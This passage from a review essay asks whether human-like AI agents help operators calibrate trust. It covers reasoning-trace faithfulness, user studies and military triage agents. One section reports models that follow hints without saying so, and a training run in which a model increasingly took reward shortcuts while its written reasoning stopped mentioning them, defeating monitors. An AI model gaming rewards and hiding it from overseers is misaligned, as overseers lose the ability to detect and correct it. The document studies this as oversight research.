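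This is fairly good evidence that the layer didn't represent blocking. However, the layer helped choose the type of action, such as a click, while another part of the network chose where on the screen to click, and that part might have represented blocking. This is less likely because the network never went around the green beacon. The method can also test only concepts that somebody thought to include, so it might miss an unfamiliar feature that the network relies on.

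Hand-chosen features at least let an operator check the inputs. If the drone's display gives the depth as 2 metres and she can see that the street is nearly dry, she knows the decision is based on a mistake, even if she can't tell why the sensor or the image software made it. A network that maps pixels directly to turns may have no such value to check.

### People's own explanations

People are often wrong about why they chose something, so an agent's explanation isn't necessarily good because it resembles the reason a person would give. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of an influence on their response, even a large one.

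*Stranger than Fiction* recounts their best-known example, in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and then explained why. Position had a strong effect on the choice, with people tending to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave position as a reason.

Researchers still dispute how far this result generalises. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study as evidence that introspection is untrustworthy. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* notes that different areas of psychology have reached very different answers about how much introspective access people have. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people can work out the right reason from a general theory of how minds work without observing their own, so even a correct report doesn't show that they have introspective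 access. A shopper who had read about the stocking study might correctly attribute their choice to position without having noticed its effect.

An explanation that sounds human is not necessarily faithful, and this applies equally to the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. A faithful explanation may also sound strange, because people don't experience their choices as retrieval probabilities. A colleague would sound odd saying "62 percent of the weight came from a search four steps ago", even if IBL were exactly right about human memory. Researchers can test the drone's claim by deleting that search from its memory and running the decision again. Psychologists can't delete a shopper's memory, but they can rearrange the stockings and see whether the choice follows the position.

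## Language-model agents that reason in human words

A search drone could also run on a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Given a report on the flood, it might write "The water at the school is rising, so I should go there before the flats", and then turn towards the school. This is a reasoning trace, text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The operator could read it in seconds, and it would sound far more like a colleague than a list of retrieval probabilities does. But the drone's policy is still learned, and she can't read the weights that hold it. Its writing gives it surface resemblance to a person, but it has process resemblance only if something like the written reasoning produced the turn.

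### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the trace followed by the answer, the probability of the whole text is

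$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each token of the trace becomes an input to everything after it, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. This is why traces tend to make answers more accurate. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, so something in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the trace. The network also does a lot of calculation between tokens that it doesn't write down.

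Training doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning trace describe how it reached its answer. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. This makes a trace that precedes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the trace is accurate. Users may not see the trace anyway. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead.

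### Testing whether a trace is faithful

Most tests of whether a trace matches the model's actual reasoning change the prompt or the trace and observe the effect, because researchers can't read that reasoning directly. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early tests from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in prompts and found that models gave plausible reasons for answers that came from the cues. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended much on the part that was missing or wrong.

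Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the first method to models trained to reason. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If a model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39 percent.

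They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Nobody was penalising the reasoning traces, so avoiding a penalty can't explain the omission.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked if the school is taller than the flats and when asked if the flats are taller than the school, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may just have been inclined to say yes. Models trained to reason did better than others but were not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test,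 using only one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were also substantially more faithful than ordinary ones.

Asking a model afterwards whether its reasoning trace influenced its output is not a reliable check. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge this influence.

#### What happens when training penalises the trace

Developers can make traces less faithful without meaning to. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage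 that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the model's written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept writing about shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty likely caused the decline in such mentions. This was a small run and not part of a production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the problem probably does because the mechanism is simple.

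#### The case for reading traces anyway

The same run also provides some of the best evidence that traces are useful. At the start of training, the reasoning mentioned almost 89 percent of the shortcuts, so a reader would have caught most of them. The rates in the hint experiment were only 25 and 39 percent.

The difference may come from the type of task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, because the hint is in the prompt and the answer is a single letter. A shortcut in a long programming task takes several steps, and a model that can't work them all out between one token and the next has to write some of them down. Supporters of monitoring have long made this argument. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post from the evaluation group METR, by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, which argues that traces may be highly informative even when they are "unfaithful"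 by the usual tests.

I find this argument fairly convincing, but it helps the drone's operator less than it helps someone checking a day's programming. Choosing between a school and a block of flats is more like answering a multiple-choice question. The model could easily make that choice without writing out its reasoning, so the trace might well leave out the reason. The trace would be more reliable if the model were planning the whole afternoon's search.

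A trace can also be faithful but not very useful. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the trace to keep track of the model. A model might never misstate its reasons but leave out a key factor, and the operator would be no better able to predict its next move.

### What readers take from a trace

Even a trace that shaped the answer helps only if people can tell which parts mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with a method much like deleting a search from the IBL drone's memory. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 easy maths problems and removed one sentence at a time. If the meaning of a later sentence changed when the model rewrote it, that sentence depended on the removed one. They switched off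 the randomness in the model's choice of words, so only the deletion could cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and people had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 percent, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the people chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

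One example of what went wrong is a question about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options repeated the problem, including the 60 metres, but the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to write a question about what it should find first.

Deleting the sentence about the 60 metres made no difference because the figure was still in the prompt. A person who picked that sentence would have been wrong about the effect of deleting it, but right that the target sentence repeats its information. Levy and colleagues also had to leave out the sentence just before the target, which is often where a reader would expect the link to be. The experiment shows that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they may still understand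 other things about a trace.

The results also differed a lot between models. People scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. An operator who had learned to read one model's traces might misread another's.

#### Judging answers with a trace

In practice, an operator mostly wants to know whether to accept the agent's decision. Palod and colleagues gave people eight hard science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw something different alongside the answer. The third column follows from the accuracy figures in the paper:

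| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's own conclusion that they are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. But the trace didn't help people catch mistakes, which is where an operator most needs help. Each percentage in the two middle columns is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a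 few points mean little.

The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people check it, and people aren't good at choosing the layout. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted mistakes in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the mistakes in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and tended to report high trust but little willingness to check. An operator who could choose how her drone displayed its reasoning might well choose a format that made her worse at supervising it.

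### Guessing what a model can do from what it has done

People also form expectations of an agent by watching it. If a colleague can do calculus, we assume he can add, and we are nearly always right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines what happens when people make this kind of inference about language models.

In one study, researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 types of task. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could predict fairly well.

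But language models don't always follow these patterns. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions some footballers were playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly, then got a sum wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

A more capable model can therefore be worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is more capable, but someone who sees it do advanced calculus will trust it with basic calculus too, and get wrong answers. The first model's user would avoid these errors because they would never ask it to do calculus.

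To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its answers. If $b$ is how likely a person thinks a correct answer is, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much it matters to expect a wrong answer. It corresponds to a person who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ means relying on it at 50 percent confidence and $\alpha = 99$ means waiting for 99 percent. These are the scores for three of the eight models, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

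| Confidence required | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. This result is well known, but the evidence that GPT-4 was the worst is weak. At 99 percent, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and a gap of 0.013 means that people expected a correct answer to those questions about 60 percent of the time for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues also estimated the scores from only 500 pairs of questions and took people's expectations from the small language model rather than from people. It seems safer to conclude that people were about equally overconfident about every model's mistakes, and that GPT-4 had no advantage there despite being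 much more capable.

All eight models are obsolete. Current ones make few mistakes on questions like these, but the mistakes they do make could be just as hard to foresee.

A newer experiment suggests that people may mind strange mistakes less than one would think. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on either the simplest or the most complex ones. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, offering an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones. The difference was not significant.

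Both patterns of failure were easy to notice, which may be why they had much the same effect. Anthis and colleagues point out, in line with the rival view, that people rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. But the researchers chose where the tool failed, and a real language model's failures rarely follow such a clear pattern.

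### Expecting a model to choose as you would

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports the experiment most directly relevant to the case for human-like agents. Participants made a series of economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much to share. After making each choice themselves, they predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and they earned a bonus if their prediction was close.

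In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also expected the model to choose as they had. A person who took more risks predicted a more adventurous model. He and colleagues describe the prediction as

$$\rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar a + r\,(y-\bar a)$$

where $a$ is the person's own choice, $\bar a$ is the average person's choice and $y$ is the model's. A perfect forecaster would have $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$, which leaves only $y$. Suppose the average person would put $50 into a risky investment, the operator would put in $70 and the model puts in $90. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, she would predict 35 + 25 + 8 = $68.

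This is good evidence that people predict an agent partly by consulting their own minds, which is the first premise of the case for human-like agents. When other participants predicted people instead of GPT-4o, they relied on their own choices about as much, but their predictions were far more accurate because people's choices are more like each other's than like GPT-4o's.

This result supports behavioural rather than process resemblance, although a supporter of Cognitive AI could fairly cite it. It is also a warning about language models in particular, because people used themselves as a guide to an agent that only wrote like them, and those with more experience of AI did no better.

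He and colleagues also show, in a mathematical model, that bringing an AI's preferences somewhat closer to people's could make things worse. If people already overestimate how much the AI shares their preferences, the change may lead them to hand over decisions they should have kept.

A language model's choices can also resemble those of the wrong people. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, gave models a hunting game in which two players earn 5 points each if both go for the stag, while a player who goes for a hare earns 1 point. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement was 0.60 with expert judges and 0.07 with 30 ordinary participants. Adding "You are risk averse" to the prompt could change the model's choice, so an operator would need to know what was in the prompt as well as what kind of person the model resembled.

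### Centaur and hybrid agents

If behavioural resemblance is what helps, a designer could train a language model directly on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) created such a model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment, which makes it a serious rival to IBL as a predictor of human choices. It could also predict choices when a task's cover story changed and in some new types of task. The training also made its internal activity a better match for recordings of people's brains.

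Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a single model of human cognition. Critics reply that a model can predict people's choices without explaining them. A model of human memory ought to fail where people do, but Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven.

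Centaur's match with brain recordings is some evidence that its process is human-like, but a loose match could arise in many ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human traits into a model too easily, and against dismissing an ability because it doesn't work in a recognisably human way. Centaur may predict people very well without thinking like them. If so, researchers could use it in place of the network that copies the cognitive drone's choices, to test whether a human-like process helps operators.

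Hybrid agents put a language model inside a structure borrowed from cognitive science. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a general design in which the agent has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for past events, facts and skills. The agent repeatedly retrieves memories, proposes actions, evaluates them and carries one out.

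This gives the operator some records that don't depend on the model's own account. If a separate program fetches past searches from the drone's memory, it can log exactly which ones it fetched. But the language model still determines how those searches are used, so the log would show that the drone had retrieved the search at the school, not whether that search affected the drone's decision.

### A pilot with talking robots

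*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid of this kind against a learned policy. A person and a robot arm took turns placing blocks to build one structure. Each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side and couldn't see the other's picture.

In the hybrid, a language model chose a subgoal and then a move, and a conventional program rejected any move that was physically impossible. The full version also estimated the person's hidden picture. For each possible picture, the language model predicted what the person would do, and the robot compared those predictions with what the person had actually done. A second version left this step out. The third robot used a policy trained by reinforcement learning through self-play. Five graduate students worked with all three:

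| Robot | Average trust afterwards | Average steps | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal estimate | 84.9 | 5.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Language model only | 81.1 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 10.2 | 1 of 5 |

Trust had averaged 68.6 beforehand. The four students who didn't finish with the third robot gave up in frustration.

The gap is large, but five people is a very small sample, and the robots differed in more than how they made decisions. The language-model robots could talk with people to explain a move, answer a question or take a suggestion. Mangalindan and colleagues describe no such ability in the third robot. People may have trusted the first two because they could ask what the robots were doing.

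The third robot's learned policy also had the usual weakness of self-play: it built well with a copy of itself but was nearly useless with any other partner. In simulations, two copies finished every time, in an average of 5 steps, while two language-model agents finished only 60 percent of the time and took an average of 12. A copy paired with a language-model agent never finished within the 15-step limit. A policy trained to avoid private conventions might have done much better with the students.

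Nobody asked the students to predict a robot's next move either. A larger study could have the learned robot announce its next move in plain words and keep the language-model robots silent in some trials. If people still trusted the silent language-model robots more than the learned robot and predicted their moves better, the way those robots make decisions would explain part of the difference.

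## Whether resemblance improves the calibration of trust or only raises it

The students in the block-building pilot put more trust in the robots that could talk, and those robots finished the task. But a friendly voice might also lead people to trust a robot that keeps failing. Researchers can test whether human-likeness improves calibration or only raises trust by measuring how often people accept an agent's decisions when it is right and when it is wrong. The gap between these rates should widen if calibration improves, while both rates should rise by about the same amount if only trust does.

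Suppose a search drone chooses between two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. With a plain display, the operator accepts 70 percent of its right decisions and 40 percent of its wrong ones. The engineers then give the drone a name and a warm voice without changing how it flies, and both rates rise by ten percentage points.

| Drone | Accepted, agent right | Accepted, agent wrong | Rejected, agent right | Rejected, agent wrong | Correct outcomes |
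|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 68 |
| With a name and voice | 64 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 74 |

The operator now accepts 74 percent of all decisions instead of 64, which is closer to the drone's accuracy of 80 percent. But she is no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, since her acceptance rates for the two still differ by 30 points. She gets more cases right only because the drone is usually right and she had been rejecting its decisions too often.

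If the drone's accuracy is $a$, and she accepts a share $h$ of its right decisions and $f$ of its wrong ones, her share of correct outcomes is

$$a\,h + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Adding ten points to both $h$ and $f$ changes this by $0.1\,(2a-1)$. She gains 6 points if the drone is right 80 percent of the time, gains nothing at 50 percent and loses 2 points at 40 percent. If accepting a wrong decision is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the gain at 80 percent disappears. The voice would affect her the same way whether the drone was good or bad, so she can't use it to judge which kind she has.

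Few studies report both rates, and ratings of trust are a poor substitute. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reviewed research on decision aids and found that when people said they trusted a system less, they didn't consistently rely on it less.

### A car with a name and a voice

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on surface resemblance. People in a driving simulator drove an ordinary car, rode in a self-driving car, or rode in a self-driving car with humanlike features. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, these features were only a voice, a name and a gender.

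The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* reports that people who rode with the more human car said they trusted it more. They also stayed calmer during a simulated accident, as measured by heart rate, and blamed the car less for it. The heart rates suggest that people weren't just being polite about the car on a questionnaire.

But the experiment can't show whether trust became better calibrated. MindBlog's *Wave of the future* (2014) notes that the researchers had programmed the crash to be unavoidable, so it was reasonable to blame the car less. Testing whether people could tell avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones would have required showing them both. If a voice also softens blame for avoidable crashes, passengers will be slower to learn where the car fails.

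In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley explained that General Motors funded the work and that the carmakers' main difficulty was getting people to use self-driving cars at all. More trust helps with that whether or not it is warranted, so calibration was not the sponsor's main concern either.

Human-like features may also affect how well trust survives mistakes. In 2016 Ewart de Visser and colleagues found that people's trust in more human-like advisers was more resilient. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) describes earlier research in which people who saw a person and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. If operators overreact to a machine's rare mistakes, a human-like manner might bring their trust back to about the right level. But if a drone has started failing because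 its camera is damaged, the operator should trust it less, and a human-like manner could delay that change.

A more recent experiment suggests that surface resemblance can also make people more responsive to other evidence. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) reports that people consulted an AI-powered doctor called Dr. Alex and then learned whether a separate chatbot agreed. Agreement raised their confidence in the recommendation and disagreement lowered it, but only among people who thought Dr. Alex seemed human. Their greater responsiveness would improve calibration if the chatbot tended to be right when it disagreed, but would make them easier to mislead if it was often wrong.

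Giving an AI a human-like appearance doesn't reliably improve team performance. In *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, Blaha and Morris (2023) report that people often prefer expressive robots, but that other studies found that giving an AI a human-like body had no effect on team performance.

### Whether familiar mistakes are easier to catch

Behavioural resemblance seems more promising, because it concerns what the agent does. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested something close to the argument that an operator will know where to check an agent that goes wrong in the same places as people, because she knows from experience where those places are. Their results mostly count against it.

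The researchers chose three tasks: guessing whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and whether a face belonged to somebody over 21. They first had 305 people answer 50 questions on one of these tasks to see which questions people found hard. They then built decision aids by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. One kind of aid was wrong only on the questions people most often got wrong, another only on those they most often got right, and a third on random questions. Within each task, they compared aids with the same accuracy.

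Another 596 people each worked with one aid. They answered each question, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. For the first 25 questions, they learned whether their answer and the aid's were right, so they could see how the aid behaved. For the last 25, they got no feedback but earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each mistake.

The table shows how often people switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their own. The percentages follow from the statistical model in the paper:

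| Where the aid made its mistakes | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where most people do | 47% | 34% |
| At random | 37% | 21% |
| Where most people don't | 36% | 12% |

When the aid made human-like mistakes rather than random ones, people's acceptance of right advice rose by 10 points and of wrong advice by 13. They trusted the aid more but were no better at judging it, which is very close to the invented example of the drone with the voice.

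Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report finding no evidence that similarity affects how well people tell good advice from bad. This seems too cautious, because the gap between people's responses to good and bad advice was nearly twice as large for the aid with the least human-like mistakes as for the one with the most human-like mistakes. The least human-like mistakes were easier to catch because they were on easy questions, where people usually know the answer and ignore wrong advice. On hard questions, people have little to check the advice against.

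#### When the agent agrees with the operator

Those percentages leave out cases where the aid agreed with the person's first answer, and these may matter more. The aid with human-like mistakes agreed 74 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the aid whose mistakes were least human-like. Once an aid agreed, people almost never changed their minds, even when both were wrong.

Estimates based on the paper's averages suggest that, with the most human-like aid, people's final answers matched about 85 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. With the least human-like aid, they matched about 70 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. People's final accuracy differed much less, at roughly 69 and 72 percent, because they also rejected more right answers from the less human-like aid. With either aid, they would have done slightly better by accepting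 every answer, since the aids were right about 75 percent of the time.

People rated the most human-like aid about 0.6 points more predictable than the least human-like one on a five-point scale. They also thought it was about 6 percentage points more accurate, although it wasn't. The higher predictability rating was probably deserved, but the researchers didn't ask anybody to forecast an aid's answers. Someone who always guessed that the most human-like aid would agree with her would have been right 74 percent of the time. With the least human-like aid, she would have been right only 57 percent of the time, even if she had learned to guess the opposite of her own answer.

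People were most likely to accept mistakes from the aid they could predict most easily, because it tended to be wrong when they were. This is a serious problem for the argument in favor of human-like agents.

The argument about familiar mistakes could still hold in other settings. The participants could only keep their answer or switch, so recognising that a question was hard didn't help them answer it. A drone operator who recognised a hard case could send a second drone or ask a colleague. An experienced operator might also have learned to avoid a common human mistake, as a flying instructor knows what students do wrong. Researchers could test whether people make use of recognising hard cases by letting them pay a small amount for a second opinion and checking whether they buy it in the right cases.

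#### Movements that people can follow

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) studied how an agent's search strategy affects trust. Eighty people looked for odd circles in a hidden grid while an automated agent did the same. The agent moved back and forth like a lawnmower, wandered at random, or went straight to each odd circle. It reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the circles it had found.

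People trusted the searcher more when it reported more of what it found, which is a sign of good calibration. But they also trusted it more when its strategy was easier to follow. The lawnmower pattern was the most predictable, and people in earlier trials had often used it, so either human-likeness or consistency could explain the result. The searcher that went straight to its targets performed very well but looked much like the random one, so an operator who judged the two by their movements could easily trust the better one too little.

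### Agents that share an operator's values

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run the largest programme on whether people rely more on agents that decide as they do. The programme, In the Moment, is meant for situations such as battlefield medicine, in which two experienced people may disagree and neither is clearly wrong (DARPA, 2022). DARPA defines trust in this programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, according to Turek (2024), who works at the agency. This definition is closer to reliance than to a belief that the algorithm is trustworthy.

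The programme concerns medical triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough help for everyone. Researchers describe each decision-maker by a few attributes, such as how strongly a medic favours members of their own unit, or how much it matters to them that a patient caused the incident. They then steer an agent towards the same values. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a language model read a scenario and had to pick the option that fitted a target, such as high or low risk aversion.

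This kind of agent has values similar to the medic's and so makes similar choices, but it doesn't have to reach those choices the way the medic would. In the Moment is therefore evidence about behavioural resemblance, even though its aims sound like those of Cognitive AI.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether people trust agents more when the agents decide as they do. The participants were 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They first made triage decisions that revealed their own attributes. They then saw decisions by three agents and rated their trust in each: one set to match their attributes, one set to differ from them, and a standard agent set to do neither. Participants trusted an agent more when its decisions were more similar to their own, with a correlation of about 0.22.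 When they had to choose between the matched agent and the standard one, they delegated to the matched agent 85 percent of the time.

The two results are compatible, though they look very different in size. Similarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings, which also depend on how generously each person rates. Having people choose directly between two agents removes most of that variation, so even a small preference can decide the outcome.

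People with no medical training react in much the same way. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, had 263 civilians make triage decisions and then rate their trust in artificial decision-makers that had faced similar cases. Someone who had treated an injured child first might see an agent do the same with a different child and a different injury. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the agent had made the same choice as the participant.

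Smith and colleagues also varied whether people saw an explanation. They write that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the agent, but in their estimates, leaving out the explanation reduced trust more when the agent had made the opposite choice to theirs. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations.

#### Calibration without right answers

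In the Moment can't compare right decisions with wrong ones, because it deliberately studies decisions with no agreed right answer. It found that medics trusted an agent more when its decisions were closer to the ones they would have made. If a medic has to hand over a decision that depends on values, deciding as the medic would have is a large part of the agent's job, so an agent that matches the medic better is doing its job better. In this sense the medics' trust was somewhat calibrated, and the result shows more than that people like to be agreed with. It is the best evidence that resemblance can do more than raise trust regardless of how well an agent does its job.

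Real triage also involves questions that have right answers, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally. An agent might share a medic's values perfectly and still misjudge injuries. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on an agent's accuracy and available actions as well as its values. Delegating every possible problem requires almost perfect agreement on values, but for a particular problem it can be best to delegate to an agent with quite different values if it is sufficiently better informed than the person delegating.

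The published results don't show whether people make this trade-off well. Researchers could test this by varying the two properties independently, so that some agents shared the medic's values but misread injuries, while others read injuries well but had different priorities. If people kept delegating to the like-minded agent after it had misread several injuries, they would be overlooking its incompetence because it shared their values.

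This will matter more as the programme continues. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors, says that a second phase began in April 2025 and aims to delegate decisions without human supervision. An operator who can't step in during a case has to judge beforehand whether the agent is good enough, so she has much less chance to correct misplaced trust.

### People who want an agent to reason as they do

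Evidence about process resemblance is much thinner and consists mostly of what people say they would prefer. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described three imaginary AI systems to 150 people and told them that all three were equally accurate. The first couldn't explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained itself accurately and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

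Most people preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions, the allocation of medical care and military targeting. They were least likely to care about it for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. When the researchers asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, over a quarter of people said it was essential for the AI to decide as they themselves would with enough time and information.

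The wording probably helped the third system, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful". The survey also couldn't show whether people who got such a system would use it better. Keswani and colleagues argue that familiar reasoning should be easier to understand, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. The closest evidence they cite is a study of dermatologists, who put more trust in an AI for diagnosing skin cancer when its explanations overlapped more with their own. That extra trust was well calibrated if the AI was more often right in those cases, but otherwise the doctors were trusting it more just for agreeing with them.

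Keswani and colleagues quote critics who hold that trust in a system "should be primarily based on its objective performance". They reply that accuracy is among the most important things, but that some people won't hand over grave decisions to a system that reasons differently from them, however accurate it is. This is a good reason to build systems that reason as people do, since an accurate system can't save lives if nobody uses it. But it concerns whether people will adopt an agent, and an operator who has adopted one still has to notice when it is wrong.

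### What people stop checking

An agent's resemblance to humans can mislead people about what it can do. An operator may assume a drone that explains a flood map clearly can also read one, much as the people in Vafa and colleagues' study misjudged language models.

People also expect human-like agents to make human kinds of error. An operator might watch a human-like drone closely late in a long shift, when a person would be tired, and relax in the morning. The drone doesn't get tired, but it might fail in the morning, when she is watching less closely, because low sunlight interferes with its camera.

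Feeling like part of a team can reduce checking further. Blaha and Morris describe a 1995 experiment in which Clifford Nass and colleagues led people to believe that their results depended on a computer's performance as well as their own. These people saw the computer as more like themselves, thought better of its information and were more open to its influence. The effect did not require the computer to have a face or voice. Blaha and Morris warn that making a system seem like a good teammate may create a gap between what it can do and what people think it can do.

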